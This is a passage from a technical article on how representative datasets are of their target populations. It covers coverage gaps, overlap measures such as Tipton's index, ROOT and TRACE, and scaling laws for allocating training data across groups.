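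Methadone prevented more relapses in most of the population, but buprenorphine seemed to work better for Black people with no history of cannabis use. This group's selection odds relative to the average were 0.91, which amounts to a PPR for that combination of traits. This is well inside the usual band, so a group with a very unusual estimated effect would have passed the check. These estimates are shaky because they come from small parts of a fairly small trial. The trial also required participants to collect buprenorphine almost daily, whereas patients normally get a prescription for several weeks. Removing the two poorly covered groups reduced the standard error of the average effect only from 4.68 to 4.67 points, so the gaps made little difference to the precision of the average, although they would matter to a doctor treating someone from one of those groups.

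The PPR can also be calculated for combinations of characteristics. In dataset A, it is 2.0 for young women and older men and 0 for the other two groups, which makes the gap obvious. This works when there are only a few combinations and someone has counted how common each is in the population. With twenty characteristics, nearly every combination is missing from the data, and the table of ratios is useless. Ratios for combinations also don't show which characteristics matter.

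### Tipton's generalizability index

Tipton (2014), in *How Generalizable Is Your Experiment?*, proposed a single number for the similarity of a sample and a population across all the recorded covariates together. An analyst calculates it as follows:

1. Pool the records in the dataset with records from the target population.
2. Fit a model that uses the covariates to estimate the probability that each record came from the dataset. This is the record's selection score.
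3. Compare the distribution of scores in the dataset, f_s, with the distribution in the population, f_p:

β = ∫ √(f_s(s) f_p(s)) ds

The index is 1 if the two distributions are identical and 0 if they have no scores in common. Wang and colleagues report that analysts often treat 0.90 or more as representative. If there are only a few groups and the model gives each its own score, the formula becomes Σ √(pᵢqᵢ), where pᵢ is a group's share of the dataset and qᵢ its share of the population. The two datasets score:

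A: 2 × √(0.50 × 0.25) = 0.71

B: √(0.55 × 0.25) + 3 × √(0.15 × 0.25) = 0.95

Dataset B passes and dataset A fails, the reverse of the verdict from the PPRs, and the index is right in both cases.

The index is right about dataset A only because the selection model allowed for combinations of age and sex. A common default is a logistic regression with one term for age and one for sex. Neither variable on its own helps to predict whether a record came from dataset A, so this model would give every record the same score and the index would be a perfect 1.0. Parikh and colleagues warn that such methods can be very sensitive to the choice of selection model.

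Even with a good selection model, a dataset can score high and still have a large gap. If it is a proportional sample of 81 percent of the target population and leaves out the other 19 percent completely, its index is √0.81, or exactly 0.90, which meets the rule of thumb. The index also does not show who is missing, so an analyst still has to look for them.

The index does not reflect which covariates matter. Suppose a hospital supplies only odd-numbered patient records. If the analyst includes whether the record number is odd or even as a covariate, the index is 0.71, the same as for dataset A, although omitting the even-numbered records is harmless. Sample size also does not affect the score. A version of dataset B with 20 records, three of them from older women, would still score 0.95.

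### From treatment effects to predictions

Parikh's critique concerns the effects of treatments, but most AI models predict outcomes. More characteristics matter for predicting an outcome than for estimating a treatment's effect. Suppose smoking raises the risk of a heart attack by five points whether or not people take a certain drug. A trial can then enrol the wrong proportion of smokers and still measure correctly how many points the drug takes off the risk, but a model that predicts heart attacks has to account for smoking. For test data, the relevant characteristics are those that affect how often the model is wrong, which may include some unrelated to the disease, such as the make of the scanner.

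The objection that ratios penalise harmless imbalances is therefore less serious for AI than for drug trials, especially in medicine, where age and sex help to predict many outcomes. The objection about missing combinations is just as serious for AI, because a model needs examples of a pattern whether it is estimating an effect or a risk.

Machine learning researchers study this problem under the name of covariate shift. The mix of covariates differs between the data and the target population, but people with the same covariates have the same distribution of outcomes in both. Developers can then correct for the difference with importance weights:

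w(x) = p_target(x) / p_data(x)

Here p_target(x) and p_data(x) are the shares of the target population and of the data with covariates x, so for a few groups this is ordinary cell weighting. It works for dataset B but not for dataset A, which has no older women or young men, so the denominator p_data(x) is zero for those groups.

The usual theory of learning under covariate shift measures overlap by the χ² divergence, according to Bruns-Smith, D'Amour and colleagues, in *Tailored Overlap for Learning Under Distribution Shift*. For a small number of groups, with pᵢ and qᵢ as before, it is:

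χ² = Σ qᵢ²/pᵢ − 1

This is Kish's design effect minus 1, so it is directly related to effective sample size. It is 0.36 for dataset B and infinite for dataset A. It is infinite for any dataset that lacks a group in the population, even a group that makes up only 1 percent, whereas Tipton's index would give a dataset missing that 1 percent a score of 0.995, close to the maximum of 1.

An infinite divergence is not much help with images or text. Hardly any two photographs have the same pixels, so a new photograph is almost always strictly outside the support of the training data, but models often classify it correctly. Bruns-Smith and colleagues argue that the standard measure is too strict because it allows for any conceivable relationship between covariates and outcome. They prefer to measure overlap only for relationships that are plausible.

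If the outcome is additive in age and sex, dataset A and the population have the same average outcome, whatever the two effects are. Anyone who relies on separate PPRs for age and sex to justify an overall average is in effect assuming additivity. That assumption may be sensible, but the developer needs evidence for it from another source, because no record in dataset A could contradict it.

Liu, McGrath and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Underrepresentation when Generalizing Causal Survival Estimates*, extend the analysis to studies that follow people over time. Their variance formula contains, up to a constant, the squared importance weight multiplied by a measure of how uncertain the outcomes are. A rare combination therefore reduces precision only slightly if nearly everyone with it has the same outcome. Variation in effects between groups appears in a separate term that stays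 bounded however scarce a group becomes, which supports the view that scarcity reduces precision mainly through noisy outcomes.

The formula also has a separate weight for dropout, which can shrink a group that was well represented at enrolment. One example is a large American trial of job training. Extending its result to all eligible adults gave an estimated increase of 2.7 percentage points in the chance of finding work within 24 months, with a 95 percent interval from −10.5 to +15.9. Dropout and poor coverage at enrolment both contributed to that uncertainty.

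### When a model can extrapolate

A model extrapolates when it makes predictions for people unlike any in its training data. Meijerink and colleagues discuss the risks of extrapolation in a study of radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. They estimate how patients who received a new treatment, proton therapy, would have fared with the older photon therapy. They do this by training a model on earlier patients, who all had photon therapy, and using its predictions as the comparison.

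Some gaps make a prediction impossible. If the patients in the training data came from a hospital that did not treat tumours in a particular part of the throat, a model with tumour location as an input has learned nothing about that location. Other gaps allow a prediction but leave its accuracy uncertain. A model trained on adults can produce a risk for a 16-year-old, and the risk will be accurate if the relationship between age and outcome continues in the same form below 18. The training data cannot confirm that it does, so a developer would need other evidence, such as knowledge of how the disease develops in teenagers, and could extrapolate more safely to a 16-year-old than to a six-year-old.

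Extrapolating to a new combination of familiar characteristics carries a similar risk. Suppose a developer adds young men to dataset A, so that only older women are missing, and that the disease affects 10 percent of young women, 20 percent of young men and 30 percent of older men. An additive model can now separate the effects of age and sex, and it predicts a risk of 10 + 30 − 20 = 20 percent for older women. If age and sex interact and the true figure is 35 percent, the prediction is 15 points too low. The predicted average for the whole population is less than 4 points too low, so someone who looked only at the average might not notice.

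If older women are missing from the whole dataset, ordinary testing will not expose the mistake, because they are also missing from the part developers set aside for testing. In an illustration with synthetic data, Meijerink and colleagues checked their model on later patients who still received photon therapy. On average, predicted and actual rates of swallowing problems agreed, with a 95 percent interval of 5 percentage points either way. They caution that this does not guarantee accurate predictions for the proton patients, whom doctors had selected because they differed from the others.

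They do see a use for checking one variable at a time. In their example, the earlier and later patients came from the same hospital. They accept that separate distributions don't tell the whole story, but think that the distributions and this knowledge together can give enough confidence that no combination is structurally missing. That seems reasonable, and it suggests that matching proportions in a table of marginal PPRs are reassuring when a single process, open to everyone in the target population, produced the data. They are much less reassuring when a developer has assembled the data from specialised sources, as with dataset A, where a reader would learn more from the names of the two hospitals than from the ratios.

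### Where counts still matter

A group can be present in the data and still get worse results because it is small. Nieser and Cochran (2023), in *Quantifying and reducing inequity in average treatment effect estimation*, worked out how much worse. They consider researchers who estimate one average effect from a whole sample and apply it to every group in it. For each group, the error is the difference between that estimate and the group's own effect. If nobody knows in advance which groups will respond differently, the expected squared error for group 1 exceeds that for group 2 by:

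φ²(p₂ − p₁)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' shares of the sample, and φ² is the average squared difference between the effects in any two groups. The gap grows in direct proportion to the disparity in representation, and it disappears if the treatment works equally well in every group. (The abstract says that less represented groups have lower error, but this is a slip, since the equation and the main text say the opposite.)

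Suppose three groups make up 70, 20 and 10 percent of a sample, and effects typically differ by 5 points between groups, so φ² is 25. Ignoring sampling error, the overall average effect will typically be wrong by about 1.3 points for the largest group, 3.8 for the middle one and 4.1 for the smallest. Equal shares would make the typical error about 2.9 points for every group, which is still sizeable because a single number cannot fit three different effects.

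The result holds on average over many studies but can fail in any one of them. Nieser and Cochran constructed five hypothetical studies with these shares. In three, the overall effect was closest to the largest group's effect. In one, it was closest to the middle group's, and in the other, it was closest to the smallest group's, which happened to fall between the other two.

This is a good reason to count people, but it offers little support for a PPR of 1. The formula includes each group's share of the sample but not its share of the population. If a population is 90 percent one group and 10 percent another, a proportional sample gives both groups a PPR of 1.0 but leaves a gap of 0.8φ² between them. To close the gap, researchers would have to sample the groups equally, which would give the smaller one a PPR of 5.

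Researchers can also estimate a separate effect for each group. The gap then depends on how precise the estimates are, and small groups usually still do worse because they have fewer records. Nieser and Cochran recommend a compromise in which each group's estimate also uses some information from the other groups. In their simulations, this generally reduced the error, particularly for small groups. An AI model can work in a similar way if it is flexible enough to learn both the patterns that groups share and those that differ between them.

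None of this solves dataset A's coverage problem. Women and men have equal shares of the dataset, so the formula gives no gap between them, but it uses only the women in the sample, all of whom are young. Nieser and Cochran say they are studying how well a result applies to groups within a sample. Coverage matters for the separate problem of applying the result to people outside the sample.

The two sides agree that an imbalance matters more if the groups respond differently. Developers often don't know whether they do, particularly when they are still deciding whose data to collect. Nieser and Cochran advise researchers who are unsure to assume that any two groups are equally likely to differ. Parikh and colleagues prefer to use the data to identify which characteristics matter, but they concede that this is impossible for people who are absent from the data. If a trial excluded pregnant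 women, researchers cannot tell from its data whether pregnancy changes the treatment's effect. Parikh and colleagues recommend using medical knowledge and the trial's entry rules to remove such people from the target population before the analysis. An AI developer in the same position could state that the model is not for pregnant patients, or collect records from them.

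## How can the people a dataset covers poorly be found?

Calculating ratios can reveal gaps only in the groups an analyst chooses to check, and the most serious gaps may be in groups nobody thought of. Several algorithms start from the individual records instead. They search for combinations of characteristics that the data cover poorly and describe the people who have them in a few words. Statisticians designed most of these algorithms for studies of treatments, but developers can use the same ideas to compare a dataset with the people a model will serve.

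### How ROOT works

Parikh and colleagues found the two poorly covered groups in the START opioid trial with ROOT, which is short for Rashomon Set of Optimal Trees. It relies on the odds that a person with covariates x comes from the target population and not from the trial:

ℓ(x) = P(target population | x) / P(trial | x)

A high ℓ, as Liu and colleagues define it, means poor coverage. Parikh and colleagues use the reciprocal, so a low value in their paper means poor coverage. In START, each participant represents about 582 people in the target population on average.

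The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pool the trial's records with records from the target population and fit a model that estimates ℓ(x).
2. Give each participant a score, which is a crude estimate of the treatment's effect from that one person, multiplied by ℓ(x). The average score, suitably rescaled, is the estimated average effect in the target population.
3. Grow a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they have used cannabis. Pick the characteristic for each question at random, favouring those that seem informative. Tentatively mark each branch "keep" or "drop", and accept the split only if it lowers the variance of the overall estimate.
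4. Repeat step 3 many times and select the few trees that give the lowest variance.
5. Let the selected trees vote on whether to keep each person.
6. Fit one short tree to the result of the vote, to describe the dropped people in readable terms.

The scores in step 2 show why poor coverage makes an estimate imprecise. START assigned about a third of its participants to methadone and the rest to buprenorphine. A participant who relapsed scores 3ℓ if assigned to methadone and −1.5ℓ if assigned to buprenorphine. A participant who did not relapse scores 0. If ℓ for some kind of person is five times the average, one relapse among them moves the estimate five times as far as usual.

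Dropping people can also raise the standard error, because fewer participants remain. The squared standard error is the sum of the scores' squared deviations from their average, divided by the square of the number of participants. If a tree drops a tenth of the participants, the standard error falls only if their squared deviations average more than about 2.1 times everyone else's, ignoring any change in the average score. Dropping one group also changes how much the others contribute, so ROOT has to recalculate the overall variance at every split. Ordinary tree algorithms evaluate each branch separately and cannot do this.

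The name comes from the Japanese film *Rashomon*, in which several people give conflicting accounts of the same event. Many trees can be almost equally good and still describe the poorly covered people differently, so a vote should be more stable than any single tree. Parikh and colleagues grew about 5,000 trees and selected five for the opioid trial. *Package {ROOT}* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents software that grows only ten trees by default, so users who keep that setting may get different groups from one run to the next.

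### What ROOT's results are worth

Parikh and colleagues compared ROOT with simpler ways of deciding whom to drop. Two used a cut-off on the selection odds, one fixed in advance and the other chosen to minimise the variance. They also tried deciding separately for each combination of covariates. Negative effects in the table favour methadone.

| Method | Share of target population kept | Effect on relapse (points) | Standard error |
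|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everyone | 100% | −9.7 | 4.680 |
| Fixed cut-off | 88.4% | −8.6 | 4.750 |
| Best cut-off | 93.8% | −10.2 | 4.676 |
| Each combination separately | 88.8% | −27.7 | 4.612 |
| ROOT | 99.3% | −12.2 | 4.666 |

The fixed cut-off dropped more than a tenth of the target population and made the estimate less precise. Deciding each combination separately gave the lowest standard error but dropped many people whom the trial represented well, which Parikh and colleagues consider a possible sign of overfitting. ROOT dropped very few people, with similar precision.

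However, the changes in the estimated effect are suspect. If dropping 0.7 percent of the population moved the true average from −9.7 to −12.2, the effect among the people dropped would have to be about +340 points, but no effect on the risk of relapse can exceed 100. Most of the change must therefore come from the instability of the weighted estimate.

ROOT can also drop a group that is not scarce. *Generalizability Path Example*, a tutorial for the software, uses simulated data on 2,000 participants in a diabetes trial and a target population of 8,000. People aged 45 and over make up 15.4 percent of the trial and 15.3 percent of the population, a PPR of 1.0. Black people make up 17.2 percent of the trial and 31.5 percent of the population, a PPR of 0.55. ROOT drops all the Black participants, then everyone else aged 45 and over, and then the remaining people who are on a diet programme.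 It labels all three groups under-represented.

The label "underrepresented" is probably wrong for the older group. Participants aged 45 and over who are not Black make up 13.0 percent of the trial. If age and race are unrelated in the simulated population, they make up about 10.5 percent of it, so their PPR is about 1.24. Hou and colleagues define an underrepresented group as one with both limited overlap and an unusual treatment effect, but ROOT only minimises variance, and a group can raise the variance without being scarce. An analyst should therefore calculate the PPR of each group ROOT finds before deciding that it needs more recruits.

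ROOT can also miss gaps. The software estimates ℓ with logistic regression, which by default misses absent combinations of characteristics when the proportions of each characteristic match, as Tipton's index does. Users can add columns for combinations, but only for those they think of in advance. Parikh and colleagues also found in simulations that ROOT has difficulty producing a short description when many characteristics alter the treatment's effect. Like any method that uses recorded covariates, it cannot detect a gap in a characteristic that nobody recorded.

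AI developers usually have no treatment effect to estimate, but the software accepts any quantity the user wants to minimise. A developer could replace the treatment effect with a model's errors on test data and search for the groups that make the model's estimated error rate in the target population most uncertain.

### Rare from the start or lost along the way

In a study that follows people over time, a group can be scarce because few of its members enrolled or because many dropped out. These problems have different remedies, but ROOT does not distinguish between them. Liu and colleagues designed an extension, TRACE (Temporal Rashomon Analysis of CEnsored data), to do so. In statistics, people are "censored" if their outcome is unknown because the study lost contact with them.

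Analysts usually correct for dropout by giving extra weight to similar people who stayed. The weight is one divided by the probability of staying, so it grows quickly as more people leave. If 97 percent of a group stay from each month to the next, 48 percent remain after two years, and each of them counts for about two people. If 90 percent stay each month, only 8 percent remain after two years, and each counts for more than twelve.

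TRACE multiplies the enrolment weight ℓ(x) by the dropout weight and tests two changes. The first uses ROOT's trees to drop a group from both the trial and the target population. The second recalculates the variance as if a particular participant had been certain to stay in the study during a particular month. If dropping the group removes most of the excess variance, the group was rare in the trial from the start. If removing the risk of dropout does, the trial lost the group during follow-up, and TRACE also identifies the months responsible. If both weights are high, TRACE attributes the problem to the larger one.

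Liu and colleagues tested TRACE on simulated data with ten covariates. Two affected who joined the trial, two affected who dropped out and six were irrelevant. TRACE found the right covariates for both joining and dropout, identified the months in which dropout rose and ignored the six irrelevant ones.

They then applied TRACE to the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, which randomly offered training to some eligible applicants and refused it to others. The estimated gain for all eligible adults was 2.7 points, with an interval from −10.5 to +15.9. After TRACE dropped the poorly covered groups, the estimate was 3.4 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +8.6. The interval was 60 percent narrower but still included zero, so training may have had no effect even for the people who remained.

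The cost was high, as TRACE dropped 46.3 percent of the target population. The people it dropped were:

- married people who earned at least $8,922 a year
- unmarried people who earned at least $14,000
- married people who earned less than $8,922 but had at least 14 years of education.

They made up only 13.8 percent of the trial, a PPR of 0.30. The programme was meant for disadvantaged people, so the applicants were poorer than eligible adults in general. An ordinary table of PPRs by earnings and education would probably have revealed much of this gap, but not how much the gap widened the interval.

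Dropout mattered little. TRACE flagged 98 of the 249,096 monthly records, or 0.04 percent, most often in month 21 among people aged 24 to 42 who earned under $2,148. The count depends on the rule for attributing the problem when both weights are high. Without that rule, TRACE would have flagged 1,796 records, still under 1 percent.

### Is it legitimate to leave people out?

The narrower interval applies to fewer people. A minister deciding whether to fund training for every eligible adult learns nothing about nearly half of them from the second estimate. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and warn against confusing the two estimates or drawing conclusions about the people left out. They recommend always publishing a description of those people alongside the narrower result.

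The intervals are probably also somewhat too narrow, because ROOT and TRACE use the data to choose whom to drop and then calculate the standard error as if that choice had been fixed beforehand. Neither team has worked out how much uncertainty the choice adds.

These problems are serious for improving an estimate, but much less so for planning data collection. Liu and colleagues present TRACE as a diagnostic tool. A study needs to recruit more people from a group that was rare from the start, and to make more effort to keep in touch with a group it lost. The results from the job-training study suggest recruiting people with higher earnings and more education, if the government wants to know about them. It may not, since the programme was for people who were worse off, and the narrower question could then be more useful.

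Some researchers keep the poorly covered people in the analysis and make the assumptions about them explicit. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) splits the target population for the same opioid trial into a well-represented 90 percent and a remainder who were either scarce in the trial or excluded by its entry rules. It then varies the assumed effect in the remainder. Even if the effect there were four times as large and in the opposite direction, the overall effect would keep its sign and remain statistically significant. It would be half the effect in the well-represented group (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−4) = 0.5). This approach answers the original question, but it doesn't establish the effect for any individual in the remainder. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) tries to estimate the effect for one of the groups ROOT found,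 Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines, by allowing a limited amount of extrapolation from other participants.

A model may still be used on a group that its developer left out of the evaluation. To report the narrower result honestly, the developer has to state in the model's instructions who was excluded, and this protects those people only if users follow the instructions.

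### Describing the covered region in rules

Clinical trials publish entry criteria, such as a minimum age or a recent diagnosis, so doctors can tell whether a result might apply to a new patient. Datasets assembled from hospital records have none. In *Characterization of Overlap in Observational Studies*, Oberst, Johansson and colleagues (2019) present OverRule, an algorithm that works out equivalent rules from the data. They designed it to find the kinds of patients for whom doctors had used each of two or more treatments, but it can also compare a dataset with a target population.

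OverRule has three steps:

1. Find a short rule that covers most of the records, say 98 percent, while taking in as little as possible of the space of all conceivable patients. The algorithm estimates the size of the space a rule takes in by scattering random artificial patients across it and counting how many of them satisfy the rule.
2. Within that region, estimate each person's probability of belonging to each group, and mark the people for whom every probability is above a minimum, such as 10 percent.
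3. Find another short rule that describes the marked people. The covered region consists of everyone who satisfies both rules.

The rules combine conditions with "and" and "or", for example "(under 30 and female) or married". The algorithm penalises every extra condition, so it adds one only if the description becomes noticeably more accurate. For a dataset that contains only young women and older men, a suitable rule would be "(young and female) or (older and male)". A reader could see at once that older women are missing.

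Step 1 is necessary because a probability model gives an answer for anyone, including people unlike any in the records. If neither group contains anyone over 90, the model may still give a 95-year-old a 50 percent chance of belonging to each, and a cut-off on that probability would count the patient as covered. Oberst and colleagues also point out that a cut-off only sorts the people already in a study without describing them, so it gives doctors little help with new patients.

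On several real datasets, short rules were often about as accurate as models too complex for people to read. But OverRule does not use outcomes, so it gives a gap in an irrelevant characteristic the same weight as one that would change the result. This also means developers can use it before they have any outcomes, when collecting different data is still cheap. They have to choose the 98 percent figure carefully, because a group that makes up 1 percent of a large dataset can fall outside the rule even if it has thousands of members.

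### Finding groups without labels

ROOT, TRACE and OverRule need records that include the relevant characteristics, but many image and text datasets have no demographic information. If only one or two known characteristics are missing, a developer can pay people to label the images. *Mining the Minoria* (Dehghankar and Asudeh, 2024) considers the harder case in which nobody knows which characteristics to label. It aims to find groups that are both small in the data and badly served by the model.

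Their method looks for directions in which the data are lopsided. Each record is a list of numbers, such as measurements taken from an image, and a projection reduces the list to a single weighted sum. If a small group differs from everyone else on some combination of measurements, the right projection puts most records close together and the small group in a long tail to one side. Statisticians measure this lopsidedness by skewness. In the simplest case, a projection gives every member of a group the value 1 and everyone else 0, and if the group is a share p of the data:

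skewness = (1 − 2p) / √(p(1 − p))

The skewness is 4.1 for a group that makes up 5 percent of the data and 0 for one that makes up half, so searching for high skewness favours small groups. The developer can then check whether the model makes more mistakes on the records in the tail, and see what those records have in common.

A long tail can have other causes. Incomes are naturally skewed, and damaged images or data-entry errors can also produce extreme values. The method will also miss a small group whose measurements look typical, as will the density sampling that Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard tested. Dehghankar and Asudeh call it one possible solution and invite others.

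Government statisticians have a similar problem with people their surveys rarely reach. *Data-Driven Strategies for Detecting and Sampling misrepresented subgroups* (2024) searches a European survey of income and living conditions for hidden or rare groups, so that survey teams can sample them deliberately.

### Why overlap gets harder with more covariates

Recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that people in the dataset and the target population whose records match really are alike, but it also makes matches harder to find. In *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) worked out how severe this problem is. They compared treated and untreated patients, but their mathematics applies to any two groups, including a dataset and its target population.

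Small differences between a dataset and its target population multiply across characteristics. Suppose 100 unrelated yes-or-no characteristics are each present in 60 percent of the dataset and 40 percent of the population. The overlap is good for any one characteristic. But a typical member of the population has 40 of the characteristics and lacks 60. Each one the person has makes their full combination 1.5 times as common in the dataset as in the population, and each one they lack makes it 1.5 times rarer. The combination is therefore 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times rarer in the dataset. Since this is true of typical members of the population, a method that drops poorly covered people would drop nearly everyone.

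D'Amour and colleagues start from a condition called strict overlap. If the two groups are pooled, everyone's probability of belonging to either group must be at least η, for example 10 percent. They prove that this limits how much the groups can differ on p covariates:

average difference in means ≤ √(λB/p)

B depends on η and the relative sizes of the groups, and is about 7.1 for equally large groups when η is 10 percent. λ, the largest eigenvalue of the covariates' covariance matrix, is high when many covariates rise and fall together. For unrelated yes-or-no characteristics, it is at most 0.25. The groups' proportions can then differ by up to 42 percentage points on average if there are 10 characteristics, 13 points if there are 100, and 4 points if there are 1,000. These limits apply to the populations that supply the records, so collecting more records from the same sources does not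 relax them.

Comparing proportions one characteristic at a time can therefore reveal poor overlap. If a dataset differs from its target population by 20 points on each of 100 unrelated characteristics, the analyst can tell without a search algorithm that strict overlap at this level is impossible. Matching proportions, however, don't prove that overlap is good. Another simple check is to train a program to tell the dataset's records from the population's. If everyone has at least a 10 percent chance of belonging to either group, no program can be right more than 90 percent of the time on average, so higher accuracy on new records is a sign of poor overlap.

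The limit is looser when covariates are strongly correlated. If a few underlying factors, such as age and general health, account for most of the variation in hundreds of measurements, λ grows in proportion to the number of covariates, so the two cancel out. Images are an extreme case because neighbouring pixels are usually similar.

One way round the problem is to assume more about the outcome, which reduces the overlap required. Bruns-Smith and colleagues do this by considering only plausible relationships. In the example with 100 characteristics, weights that match every combination would have a design effect of about five million, so even a very large dataset would be nearly useless. If the outcome is additive, a regression model only has to correct for the 100 separate proportions. Its design effect is 1 + 100 × 0.2²/0.24, or about 18, so 10,000 records would give the precision of about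 570. This gain depends entirely on the outcome being additive, and the dataset has too few of the typical combinations to test that assumption.

Developers can also reduce the covariates to a short summary and require overlap only on that. If only two of the 100 characteristics affect the outcome, weights that match the combinations of those two have a design effect of only 1.4. A program can learn the summary from the data, and developers of neural networks can check for overlap in the network's internal representations instead of the raw inputs. But a summary can also hide a gap that matters. If it leaves out age, a dataset of young women and older men with the right share of each sex will seem to match the population perfectly. Developers therefore need evidence from outside the dataset that what the summary omits does not affect the outcome.

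## What share of the training data should each group get?

A developer who knows which groups are scarce in a dataset still has to decide how many records each group should get. The usual advice is to collect more from under-represented groups, which helped in a well-known case involving heart disease. The Framingham Heart Study began in Massachusetts in 1948 with nearly all White participants and did not start recruiting a more racially diverse group until 1994. Doctors used its results in the Framingham Risk Score, which combines risk factors such as blood pressure and cholesterol to identify people likely to develop heart disease. In *Dataset Representativeness and Downstream Task Fairness*, Borza and colleagues recount that the score was inaccurate for other racial groups. When researchers re-estimated the weight of each risk factor using racially diverse cohorts, the predictions were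 about equally good across racial groups.

Simpler fixes have a weaker record. British guidelines once advised multiplying the Framingham score by 1.4 for South Asian men, which nobody had tested, according to *Ethnicity and prediction of cardiovascular disease*. *Race/Ethnic Differences in the Associations of the Framingham Risk Factors* reports that risk scores perform inconsistently even when researchers rescale them for each ethnic group or include ethnicity as an input. The Framingham score and a newer British one rated as high-risk only 10 to 24 percent of the African Caribbean people who later had a heart attack or similar event.

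The Framingham case is good evidence against having almost no records from a group. It doesn't show how many are enough.

### A scaling law for groups

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that relates a group's results to the make-up of the training data. A group's loss is a measure of how wrong the model is, on average, for that group. If the training data have n records, of which n_g come from group g, then:

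loss_g ≈ σ_g²/n_g^a + τ_g²/n^b + δ_g

- The first part, σ_g²/n_g^a, falls only as the group's own records increase. The constant σ_g² sets its size (σ_g is not a standard deviation here), and the exponent a sets how fast it falls. If a is 1, doubling the group's records halves this part.
- The second part, τ_g²/n^b, falls as the whole dataset grows, whichever group the new records come from.
- The last part, δ_g, is a floor that remains however much data the developer collects.

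For example, salaries in two countries might rise by the same amount with each year of experience but start from different levels. A model can learn the effect of experience from both countries' records, but it can learn each country's starting salary only from that country's own records. Rolf and colleagues show that a linear model of this kind follows the formula with both exponents equal to 1.

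Suppose the developer can afford n records and wants the lowest average loss across a population in which group g has share q_g. The second and third parts do not depend on how the developer divides the records, so only the first matters. One more record from group g lowers the average loss by about q_g × aσ_g²/n_g^(a+1). At the best split this gain is the same for every group, because otherwise the developer could do better by swapping a record from one group for a record from another. It follows that:

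n_g = n × (q_gσ_g²)^(1/(a+1)) / Σ (q_jσ_j²)^(1/(a+1))

The table gives the first part of the loss, in multiples of σ²/n, for a population that is 90 percent one group and 10 percent another. Both groups have the same σ², and the exponent is 1.

| Split | Small group's share of data | Small group's loss | Large group's loss | Population average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% | 10.0 | 1.1 | 2.0 |
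| Best for the average | 25% | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Equal | 50% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Proportional and equal balance give the same average error across the population, and the best split lowers it by a fifth. That split follows the same square-root rule that Hadfield and Konya propose for surveys. Even a developer who cares only about average accuracy should therefore give the small group two and a half times its proportional share. More generally, Rolf and colleagues prove that if groups differ only in size, any group of below-average size should get a share of the training data at least as large as its share of the population.

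Groups usually differ in other ways too. In this example, proportional balance would be best only if the small group's σ² were a ninth of the large group's, and equal balance only if it were nine times as large. With equal constants, the small group's best share falls from 25 percent to 19 percent if the exponent a is 0.5, and to 12 percent if a is 0.1. The best split is close to proportional when extra records from a group bring little improvement.

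### What the fitted laws look like

Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets, with separate exponents for each group. They trained models to predict whether a photograph showed something that travels by air or by land (CIFAR-4), whether a skin lesion was malignant (ISIC), whether a student would earn a certificate from an online course, how many stars a reader gave a book (Goodreads), and whether an American earned over $50,000 (Adult). The table shows what the fitted exponents imply. Each percentage is a reduction in one part of the loss, not in the total loss.

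| Dataset | Groups | Cut in first part from doubling the group's own records | Cut in second part from doubling the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-4 | Animals, vehicles | 28%, 31% | Second part negligible |
| ISIC | Aged 55 and over, under 55 | 13%, 9% | Negligible for older patients, 19% |
| Online courses | Secondary education or less, more | 9%, 5% | 35%, 34% |
| Goodreads | History, fantasy | 5%, 1% | 23%, 24% |
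| Adult | Women, men | 1%, 14% | 34%, 29% |

In the photographs, pictures of vehicles barely helped the model with animals, so its performance on each group depended mainly on how many pictures of that group it had. Adding book reviews helped the model with both genres, almost regardless of which genre the reviews came from. In the skin images, data from either age group helped the model with younger patients, but only images of older patients helped it with older patients.

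These estimates are rough. When the exponent is near zero, the first part is almost constant and hard to distinguish from the floor. For fantasy reviews, the estimated σ is 0.62 with a standard deviation of 0.69. The formula for the best split also assumes that all groups have the same exponent a, but the fitted exponents often differ.

The direct measurements are easier to trust. Rolf and colleagues kept the training set the same size and varied one group's share from 0 to 100 percent. In CIFAR-4, the average loss rose sharply when animals made up less than 10 percent or more than 80 percent of the data. In ISIC, it rose when older patients made up less than 20 percent. Away from these extremes, the average loss barely changed, but the losses of individual groups sometimes changed a lot. A developer can therefore often choose a split that helps a group on which the model performs poorly,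 with little loss of average accuracy.

Rolf and colleagues also tried to compensate for a poor split during training, either by giving more weight to records from scarce groups or by minimising the loss of the worst-off group. Both methods helped most when a group was very scarce, but they helped less than a good split would have. Weighting made little difference on the course and Adult data, and it made the Goodreads model worse.

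A developer could also use the law to plan a collection. In a test on Goodreads, Rolf and colleagues fitted it to a pilot sample of 2,500 reviews from each genre, then chose the split it predicted would be best for the worse-off genre. On average over ten trials, new training sets with that split gave a lower worst-group loss than proportional or equal splits, without raising the average loss. But the recommended split depended heavily on which reviews happened to be in the pilot. For a new training set of 40,000 reviews, one genre's recommended share ranged from almost nothing to 82 percent. A pilot of this size can support only a modest adjustment to the split.

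The law also assumes that extra records never hurt, but Rolf and colleagues found an exception in ISIC, which combines images from several studies. One study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of SONIC's images were benign. Leaving them out raised the AUC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### What equal accuracy would take

The split with the lowest average loss usually leaves some groups with worse results than others. Borza and colleagues worked out what equality would require in a very simple case. Their classifier uses one number x, such as a test score. A person's true label is 1 if x plus some random noise exceeds the threshold for that person's group, and the noise has a standard deviation of σ₀ in one group and σ₁ in the other. The classifier estimates a separate threshold for each group from n₀ and n₁ records. They give the expected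 difference between the two groups' error rates as:

√(2/π) × (σ₀/√n₀ − σ₁/√n₁)

This comes from a standard result about averages. The mean of n normally distributed values with standard deviation σ misses the true mean by σ√(2/(πn)) on average. Borza and colleagues treat each group's miss as its error, and the gap is the difference between the two. It disappears when:

n₀/n₁ = σ₀²/σ₁²

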